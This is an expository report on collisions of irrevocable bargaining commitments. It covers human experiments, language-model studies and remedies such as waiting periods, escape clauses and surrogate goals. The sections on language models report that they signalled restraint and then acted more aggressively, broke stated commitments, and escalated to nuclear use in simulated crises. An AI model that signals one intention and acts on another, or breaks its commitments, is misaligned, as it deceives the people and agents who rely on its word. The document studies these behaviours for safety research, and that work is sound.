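A was sure of €2 without an agreement, so the players could also have reasonably considered it fair to split the remaining €10 equally, giving A €7 and B €5. If A insisted on this division and B insisted on €6, their demands would total €13 and they would reach no deal. The students largely settled on €6 each, but they had many rounds to learn what others considered fair. Parties to a dispute over debt or territory may have no such figure to agree on.

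The results do not contradict Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction of frequent collisions, which applies only when commitments have at least a small cost. The commitments in Jena were free and never failed, so committing to equal shares was also an equilibrium.

### When people choose how firmly to bind themselves

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose both a minimum acceptable offer and the penalty for accepting less. These responders could therefore make a weak commitment, which the students in Jena could not.

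For example, suppose a responder asks for at least 50 out of 100 and sets a penalty of 20 for accepting less. If the proposer offers 30, accepting leaves the responder with 10 rather than nothing. The responder would therefore back down, and a proposer who sees the penalty knows this. To rule out every offer below 50, the penalty has to be about 50.

Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible. The rest left themselves a way out, even though proposers were more likely to give in to fully credible commitments and a firmer commitment would probably have earned them more. Reiter describes political leaders, who have far more at stake, similarly leaving themselves a way out.

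According to Chlaß and Miettinen, Chen and colleagues also let proposers commit, and varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. Knowing about it did not change what responders did. Schelling expected people to hold back from committing if the other side might already be bound. The evidence from Jena supports him slightly, since B players asked for about €0.34 less when A could commit too. The results may differ because most of Chen and colleagues' responders could still afford to back down, so they had less to fear from an incompatible commitment.

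In other experiments, only one side could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2001 study by Fershtman and Gneezy in which players could bargain through delegates. The side that sent a delegate did better when its opponent could see the delegate's incentives, as Schelling's argument implies.

In *To Commit or not to Commit?* (2014), Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann tested a model in which two parties negotiate over a public good and neither knows the other's costs. The model predicts that commitment by one party makes agreement less likely. In the laboratory, this effect was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for motives other than money. The effect might exist but be too small for the experiment to detect.

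Unlike Chicken, the Jena experiment had no disaster loss, so its results can't show how such a loss would affect commitment. If people could lose a month's wages, they might commit less often, or they might commit more often because they would expect the other side to give way.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied much higher, though fictional, stakes. The language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

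On each turn, both models chose from a ladder of 30 options, which ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the options but not their numerical scores. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then declared an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal.

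Both sides acted at the same time. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. If both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
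| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Times it reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When Claude's actions didn't match its signals, it was usually being more aggressive than it had announced, not bluffing. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at the lowest levels of the ladder. In the middle of the ladder, they matched only 27% of the time and were more aggressive 70% of the time, like a driver in Chicken who promises to slow down and then accelerates.

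GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the scenario had a deadline. Its median peak on the ladder rose from 175 points without a deadline, slightly above where nuclear threats start, to 900 with one, close to the maximum of 1,000. In one game it was restrained for most of the first 18 turns, then launched a nuclear attack on the nineteenth. Gemini had predicted that it would stick to conventional weapons.

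Every game had a winner. Payne writes in the text that 86% of the 21 games ended in outright victory, which would be 18 games, but a table shows 19. The rest were decided on points, and none ended in mutual destruction. But 21 games are too few to show that mutual destruction is rare. Even if each game had a 13% chance of ending that way, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none.

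Some of the victories would have been disasters in real life. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time after choosing a less severe option that the simulation's accident rule then escalated. Both attacks won the game for GPT-5.2.

The accident rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher on the ladder than the model chose. Only the side that had the accident was told it was an accident. If the chance is 10% and each side takes ten such actions, at least one accident is 88% likely. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. As in Schelling's account of brinkmanship, risks that looked small on each turn soon added up to a large one.

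The models chose none of the eight options that were concessions of some kind in about 650 decisions. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time. After a tactical nuclear strike, this fell to 18%.

### What the simulation can show

The rules help explain why no model conceded. A side that held back while its opponent escalated would usually lose territory. A player that won with an all-out nuclear attack still counted as the winner, and its only penalty was the damage to its forces. Payne acknowledges that the code does not specify what the leaders should value, so the disaster loss L has no clear size in this game. A model about to lose at a deadline may have had nothing to lose by gambling.

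The signals were not commitments in Schelling's sense, because a model could ignore its own signal and the opponent saw it only after both had acted. A signal could therefore affect a model's reputation in later turns but could not force the opponent to yield in the current one. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 62–85% of each model's games and takes this as support for Schelling. It shows that the models can use the idea, but none of them could make an irrevocable commitment in these games.

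The instructions also shaped the results, because they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks. When a model playing that leader wrote that its unpredictability was useful, it was partly following those instructions. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its own style in each. The deadline results are harder to interpret because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without.

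No people played the game, so it offers no direct comparison with human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models facing a crisis between the United States and China were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne suggests that a lack of fear may be one reason the models used nuclear weapons so readily. A language model loses nothing when its fictional country is destroyed, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid of dying in a nuclear war.

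Newer models have superseded all three. By October 2026, OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Google's Flash line had reached Gemini 3.8. The win rates and signal-matching rates in the table may not apply to them.

Different models behaved very differently under the same rules in the simulation. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats. These were single games with different scenarios, but they suggest that the risk of disaster may depend heavily on which model a government or company uses.

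### Do language models keep their word?

Simpler games make it easier to measure whether models do what they say. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of several games. In each test, all the players were copies of the same model.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: friends share a bill, and each is tempted to order something expensive | 97% | 27% | 98% |
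| El Farol: everyone wants to visit a bar, but only if it isn't crowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons: each player gains by overusing a shared resource | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma: someone must bear a cost to spare the whole group a worse outcome | 29% | 62% | 66% |

No model was reliable in every game. Llama kept its word most often in the tragedy of the commons and almost never in the first two games. The volunteer's dilemma is the game closest to Chicken because each player wants someone else to give way and all suffer if nobody does. GPT broke its word least often there, but still did so in more than a quarter of cases.

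Both models also became more reliable with experience. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, Claude broke its commitments every time in the first round and 8% of the time in the tenth. GPT's rate fell from 97% to 5%. A test with only one round would have missed this improvement and made both models look very unreliable.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses six single-round games. The experimenters assign each model a public promise, and the model sees everyone's promises before privately deciding what to do. The paper concludes that leading models easily break such promises when they benefit from doing so. It also argues that a model that breaks a promise someone else wrote for it would probably break its own, but this doesn't necessarily follow. A model, like a person, might be less likely to keep a promise it did not choose.

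These tests measure honesty, not irrevocability. Even a player who keeps its promises 95% of the time can still break them.

### Chicken without a binding device

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), language models played an ordinary version of Chicken and one with a larger penalty for crashing. They also played a demand game in which two players each ask for part of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands exceed the total. Every demand is final, so players cannot choose whether to commit, and the Chicken games have no commitment step.

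*GT-HarmBench* (2026) comes closer to testing a binding device. Some of its prompts state that the other party intends to take a certain action, while others state that it has signed a legally binding contract to do so, with independent verification and damages for breach. Comparing the two would show whether models respond differently to a commitment than to a statement of intent. However, the damages only make the commitment costly to revoke. The prompts also make the model the player who has to respond, so they don't show what happens when both sides can bind themselves.

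As of autumn 2026, no published experiment appears to have let two language models each choose whether to make an irrevocable commitment in Chicken or a demand game, so how often their commitments would collide is unknown. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, and could vary the cost of commitment and the size of the disaster.

Results from it might not resemble the mixed equilibrium, in which players have to randomise. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests whether models can do this in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player will lose to an observant opponent. The models had trouble choosing with the right probabilities, and showing them their own past choices did not solve the problem. Several could be exploited even with a tool to help them.

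This could make collisions either more or less common. In Slantchev's crisis game, each side escalates 20% of the time, so if they choose independently, both escalate in 4% of crises. If two copies of a model each escalated 20% of the time but always made the same choice, they would collide in 20% of crises. If each instead always chose the more likely option, neither would ever escalate.

Researchers also cannot assume that models will learn as the students in Jena did. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models with people in a repeated public goods game. Contributions from eight of the eleven models were close to people's in the first round, but none were by the last round. People's contributions usually decline over time, but seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less.

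In the same study, models could pay to punish one another. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. A threat that makes people cooperate might therefore make some language models cooperate less.

### Agents that learn to commit together

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, learning agents can make truly binding commitments, but no agent can bind itself alone. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to accept the joint plan. The plan binds them all if everyone accepts it; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely. The agents are small programs that learn by trial and error from their own rewards, not language models.

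In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. When a plan failed, they cheated, as self-interested players would. They also learned to reject a plan to cooperate if the other agent had proposed to cheat, so a hostile partner could not easily exploit them.

In another game, no single action would benefit both agents. One agent could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, and otherwise both got 0. Taking turns would give each agent 1 over two rounds, but the agent that gained first would then have a reason to stop. The agents solved this by binding themselves to several rounds at once. In a public goods game with up to ten players, they accepted joint plans more than 99% of the time.

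Commitments of this kind cannot collide. If two drivers both propose to go straight, they can reject the plan, and neither is bound. But they then have to play ordinary Chicken, which may still end in a crash. The experiments did not include Chicken, so it is unclear how the agents would handle this.

With L = 2, each player expects 0.4 from the mixed equilibrium and gets 0.5 if both hold back, so both would accept a plan to hold back if they expected to randomise otherwise. A player confident that the other would yield would refuse, because it would expect to get 1 without a plan. A player might also refuse if it could use some other device to bind itself first.

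## Ways to keep commitments from colliding

A joint plan that binds nobody until everyone accepts it cannot cause a collision, but it doesn't stop a side from binding itself alone. Other remedies assume that each side can do this and will sometimes want to. They make commitments bind later, change their terms, make them less rewarding, or reduce the damage when two of them clash.

### Waiting periods

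A proposal called Boomerang makes every commitment provisional for a fixed time. Each side gets one chance to withdraw its commitment or let it become irrevocable. Both sides post their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each one arrived.

Suppose the waiting period is one minute and two agents are dividing a resource.

1. A posts a demand for 60% at 12:00:01.
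2. B has not yet seen it and posts its own demand for 60% at 12:00:02. If commitments took effect at once, the two would now collide.
3. During the next minute, each side sees the other's demand and decides whether to confirm or withdraw its own. It sends the system a code computed from its decision. The code works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the decision from it but everyone can later check that the sender did not change it.
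4. B's waiting period ends after A's, so B may make its decision depend on A's, but A may not make its decision depend on B's. B seals "withdraw if A confirms", and A seals "confirm".
5. When both periods have ended, the two sides reveal their decisions. A is bound to 60%, and B takes the remaining 40%.

Whatever A does, B does at least as well with the conditional decision as with an unconditional "confirm". If A withdraws, B gets 60% either way. If A confirms, B gets 40% instead of a collision. A can work this out and confirm safely, so the order of posting determines who yields.

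The deadline could easily start a new race. If each side could confirm openly at any time, both would do so immediately after posting and collide as before. If both had to wait for the last few seconds, B might confirm anyway and hope that the news reached A in time to frighten it into withdrawing. Sealing the decisions prevents this, because A cannot react to a confirmation it cannot read. The rules also let anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, so A would be foolish to show B its decision. A side that seals its decision within a second probably does not intend to withdraw, so the proposal also sets a minimum wait before sealing.

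The loser of the race to post first gets 40% instead of a disaster, but the race still rewards hasty demands. An extra rule therefore lets A make its confirmation depend on a better deal that B posts later. This brings back some of the danger at the deadline, because A can keep rejecting B's offers to get a better one, and if it rejects a very late offer, B has no time to make another. The proposal's suggested remedy is a cutoff for new offers.

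A waiting period must be longer than the verification delay and shorter than the time left before disaster. It must also cover every commitment that matters, because an agent that can bind itself faster elsewhere has no reason to wait. Persuading everyone to use one system is probably the hardest part. An agent could also announce its decision and pay a trusted company to seal it. If the company never reveals the secret used to make the code, nobody can cancel the commitment, and the announcement is as credible as the company. Finally, B might confirm unconditionally and accept a collision now so that future opponents withdraw.

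### Escape clauses

An escape clause releases a side from its commitment if that side finds the other already bound. It needs no waiting period. When both sides have an escape clause, the result depends on how the clauses are worded.

- If each clause cancels its demand whenever it meets an incompatible one, both demands lapse and the two sides are back where they started.
- If each clause applies only when the other side bound itself earlier, the later side yields. This requires a clock that both trust. If each side's own records show that it was first, neither yields and they collide.
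- If each clause applies only against an unconditional commitment, neither clause takes effect and they collide.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example with the last kind of clause. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. The first employer prefers slot 1, the second prefers slot 2, and slot 3 is nobody's favourite. An employer gets a payoff of 3 from its favourite slot, 1 from any other slot the assistants agree on, and 0 if there is no meeting. Each assistant can insist on its employer's favourite slot unconditionally, or insist on it unless the other's program is unconditional.

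An assistant that thinks the other has the escape clause should leave out its own. It then gets 3 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it includes the clause, it gets 0 if it is right, because neither clause takes effect when both have one, and 1 if it is wrong. Leaving out the clause is therefore better if the chance that the other has one is above 25%. If both assistants think the chance is that high, both insist unconditionally and there is no meeting, even though each could read the other's program.

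A more generous clause avoids that outcome but reduces bargaining power. Suppose two sides each demand 60%, either unconditionally or with a clause that cancels the demand if the other side's is incompatible. If both clauses take effect, the sides split the resource equally.

| | B has a clause | B is unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| **A has a clause** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| **A is unconditional** | 0.6, 0.4 | −L, −L |

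This is again a game of Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium, each side leaves out the clause with probability 0.1/(L + 0.5), which is 4% when L = 2, so they collide in 0.16% of disputes. If the unconditional demand is for 90% rather than 60%, they collide in 2.6%. The payoffs would be the same if the sides had to choose between an unconditional demand for 60% and no commitment at all. In this game, the clause therefore makes a commitment as safe as staying flexible, but no better at resisting an opponent who is bound.

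### Randomised refusal

In the earlier example, an agent made a demand for 60% unprofitable by accepting it only four times in five. It could have accepted slightly more often with the same effect. If an equal split is fair and A accepts B's demand for 60% with a probability just under 5/6, B's expected share is slightly less than half, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5.

The table assumes that a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. The acceptance rates are upper limits, and A should stay slightly below them.

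| B demands | A accepts up to | B's average share | A's average share | Average surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90.9% | 50% | 40.9% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 83.3% | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 66.7% | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 55.6% | 50% | 5.6% | 44.4% |

A loses more than B, but A would get nothing if it refused every unfair demand. If it accepted them all, it would get 40% in the second row and invite more such demands.

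When refusal leads to disaster, A needs to refuse less often. With L = 2 and a demand for 60%, A can accept up to (0.5 + 2)/(0.6 + 2), or about 96%, of the time. But each refusal is a deliberate collision with an opponent who is already bound, and it now destroys five times the surplus. The average loss is therefore about 19% of the surplus, slightly more than without a disaster.

The policy fails against opponents that bound themselves without knowing of it, and against any that bind themselves to punish a different idea of fairness. To work out how often to refuse, A also has to know what the demand is worth to B. Once B is bound, A would do better to accept every time, so A must bind itself to the policy or care about its reputation with later opponents. Even then, language models might not follow the policy accurately, because they have trouble randomising in matching pennies.

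The method is more attractive when two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example of clashing standards, player 1 insisted on a payoff of 0.618 and player 2 on 0.667, and they got nothing. By player 1's standard, player 2 deserves 0.618. Player 1 can therefore accept player 2's proposal just under 93% of the time. Player 2 then expects slightly less than 0.618 and player 1 about 0.535. Player 2 gains nothing by using the standard that favours it, and the players keep most of the surplus.

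This approach grew out of a rule that did not involve chance. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed accepting a seemingly unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, two agents get 8 points each if they fail to cooperate. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. They settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. The second agent gets less than the 12 it would have received under the first agent's standard, so it has no reason to exaggerate its claim. Together they gain five of the eight points that full cooperation would have added.

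A commenter suggested giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves. The agents would then get 11 and 12, wasting only one point. Others objected that a spiteful agent could claim that the other deserves almost nothing, or threaten to, without lowering its own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, such a claim lowers the payoff of the agent making it.

### Making a collision less harmful

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) looked for changes that are certain to be Pareto improvements even if nobody can predict how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

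In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert and leave the decision to expert representatives. Each representative can send the army to demand the desert or hold back. If both demand it, the countries go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could also leave their armies at home and send only their leaders. Conflicting demands would then do no harm, and each country would get 1. But either country could then gain by arming, so by default both arm.

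The countries agree on new instructions, which apply only if both adopt them. Each representative must leave the army at home and choose between demanding the desert and holding back. If both demand it, the representatives must treat the outcome as being as bad as war, perhaps because their pay depends on the outcome.

The representatives face the same numbers as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the representatives will make conflicting demands exactly when they would otherwise have gone to war, but each country will get 1 instead of −3. In the mixed equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The improvement would be safe at any other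 frequency, because every other outcome stays the same.

The arrangement works only if the representatives continue to fear an outcome that harms nobody. If they suspect that their governments will forgive them, they will demand the desert more often.

A payment can preserve this fear without a crash. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a game of Chicken in which a crash is worth −9 to each driver and every other outcome is worth 6 in total. The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving. If both write "dare", they choose a non-crash outcome and pay an outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, as in a real crash. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. In the mixed equilibrium, both write "dare" once in 36 games on average, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds, and the drivers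 share that sum however the game ends.

This arrangement works only if the losses are ones people can pay in money. It could suit two companies in a lawsuit, but no government could pay an outsider a sum equivalent to the losses from a nuclear war. The outsider must also have no influence on the drivers, because it profits when both dare.

### Surrogate goals

Threats raise a similar problem, because a target that refuses to give in may face a threatener who is bound to carry out the threat. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a remedy in which an agent adds a meaningless goal to its existing goals and hopes that threats will target that one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested this remedy in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published it in 2017.

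*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

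If both threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob can give her a reason by making his agent respond to a threat to burn $95 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. But Alice must also believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as an obstacle, since each side may not know how attractive each threat is to the other side.

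Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of giving language models a surrogate goal on 101 scenarios. Asking a model to adopt the goal worked much worse than either using a three-step procedure or training the model to respond the same way to threats against the surrogate goal and ordinary threats. In the three-step procedure, the model checks whether a message threatens the surrogate goal. If so, it rewrites the message as an ordinary threat, then answers the rewritten message in a new conversation that does not mention surrogate goals. This keeps the model from taking the threat less seriously for being harmless. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by 2026, so newer models may follow plain instructions better.

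### Two agents locked to 60%

Simulated conflict applies the idea to cases where both agents may be bound by their commitments. Suppose two agents are each about to commit irrevocably to demanding 60% of a resource. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 2.5 times the resource's value by fighting, whoever won. The expected value of war to each is therefore 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 times the resource's value, which matches a disaster loss of L = 2.

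Before locking in its demand, each agent adds the same fallback:

1. Demand 60%, and take it if the other side accepts 40%.
2. If the other side is also locked to 60% and has the same fallback, simulate the war and give the whole resource to the winner.
3. If the other side has no such fallback, act exactly as the original commitment required, even if that means war.

If both are locked, each expects half the resource instead of −2. Neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. The last step also preserves each agent's bargaining power against opponents without a fallback.

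The agents have to add the fallback before they bind themselves, because an irrevocable demand for 60% can't be changed later to include it. They also need a simulation that both trust, which may require them to reveal military secrets. The loser of the simulation must be bound to hand over the resource, or it could start a real war.

### When each side would agree

An agent might refuse such a fallback for fear that others will treat it worse for having one. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this in open-source games, assuming that the programs read each other accurately. Their main condition is that each agent is certain others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This means that if the two programs fail to agree on an improvement, the other side's program must treat the agent just as it would have treated the agent's original program.

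If both programs propose the same improvement, an agent that adds the fallback does at least as well as before, and otherwise it gets what it would have had anyway. Adding the fallback therefore never lowers its expected payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent adds the fallback when it expects to do equally well with or without it.

The two programs still have to propose the same improvement, and each side will favour a different one. One solution is for each program to list several outcomes it would accept. In the scheduling example, the first assistant can list slots 1 and 3, and the second can list slots 2 and 3. They then meet in slot 3, and neither has offered the other's favourite slot.

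DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under a further no-punishment condition, agents will choose lists that guarantee each of them at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for both agents. The guaranteed minimum is 1 in the scheduling example and 0, the payoff from conceding everything, in the report's Chicken table. The guarantee therefore removes the disaster loss but does not ensure either agent a share of the surplus.

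### Higher demands, rival improvements and early mistakes

A fallback that makes collisions less harmful may tempt agents to demand more, which could leave them much worse off than having no fallback. In the earlier calculations, when L = 2 and commitments cost almost nothing and bind 90% of the time, each side expects 40% of the surplus and they collide in 4% of disputes. If a fallback raises the payoff from a collision to 0 and neither side changes its behaviour, each expects 48%. But if both respond as though L were now 0, they collide 81% of the time and each expects less than 10%.

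The April 2026 agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem. One possible condition is that an agent must make the same demand whether or not its opponent takes part in the improvement. An agent could meet this condition by always demanding 60%, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the opponent would not take part. A stricter condition would also rule out that increase from 50% to 60%. The Center has not settled which condition agents would need to meet.

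The Center has also found a weakness in the program that DiGiovanni and colleagues use for their guarantee. The program offers its fallback to any opponent willing to renegotiate, including one that renegotiates more aggressively because of the offer. Making the offer conditional might fix this, but the Center had not yet confirmed it. It is also unclear whether the result holds when one agent commits first, and what happens if agents cannot check how an opponent would have behaved in other circumstances.

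Players who prefer different improvements could also recreate the original dispute. If A would win 80% of simulated wars, A will prefer a simulation, while B will prefer a coin toss. Lists of acceptable outcomes limit the damage but do not guarantee agreement on a good outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on randomly generated games and found that payments between players made improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could then disagree about the money too.

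An early commitment could rule out all of these arrangements. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The order of commitments may matter too, because an agent that fixes its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb the threats, has little reason to moderate its demands. The Center therefore wants to know whether surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other commitment.

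### Testing current models

The Center plans to test whether current language models make such mistakes. It will check whether they recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for the commitment. It will also check whether they suggest a safe improvement when one is clearly suitable, understand the idea once it is explained, and gather relevant information before a high-stakes decision when there is time. It will also look for overconfidence on questions that experts still dispute.

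The tests will begin with conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. The Center also wants to see whether giving a model reading material on the subject improves its behaviour.

These were only plans in April 2026. The Center expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and does not know how well findings from current models will apply to later ones. Its researchers have found that current models mostly reason poorly about safe improvements, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. It also warns that training models to be wary of commitments could delay commitments that would help.

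### Faster verification and the hotline

In 1963, Washington and Moscow set up a simpler remedy, a direct teleprinter link that cut the time each government needed to learn the other's position. In the earlier model of random waits, if two leaders each take a week on average to bind themselves, cutting the verification delay from 12 hours to 10 minutes reduces the probability of a collision from about 7% to about 0.1%.

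That benefit lasts only if the leaders continue to take a week. A message also proves little by itself. Kennedy could have used such a link to tell Khrushchev that he was bound, but Khrushchev would still have had to decide whether to believe him. And a link between capitals would not have reached the captain of B-59.

Inspecting an opponent's program gives software stronger proof of the opponent's commitments than a message does. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this transparency may also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

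Each remedy therefore leaves some cause of collision in place.

| Remedy | Cause it leaves untouched |
|---|---|
| Waiting period | Commitments made outside the shared system |
| Escape clause | The advantage of leaving the clause out |
| Randomised refusal | Opponents that bound themselves before learning of the policy |
| Surrogate goals and simulated conflict | The incompatible demands themselves, which still do full damage when an opponent has not joined the arrangement |
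| Faster verification and hotlines | Sides that commit as fast as they can verify, and people whom no message reaches |
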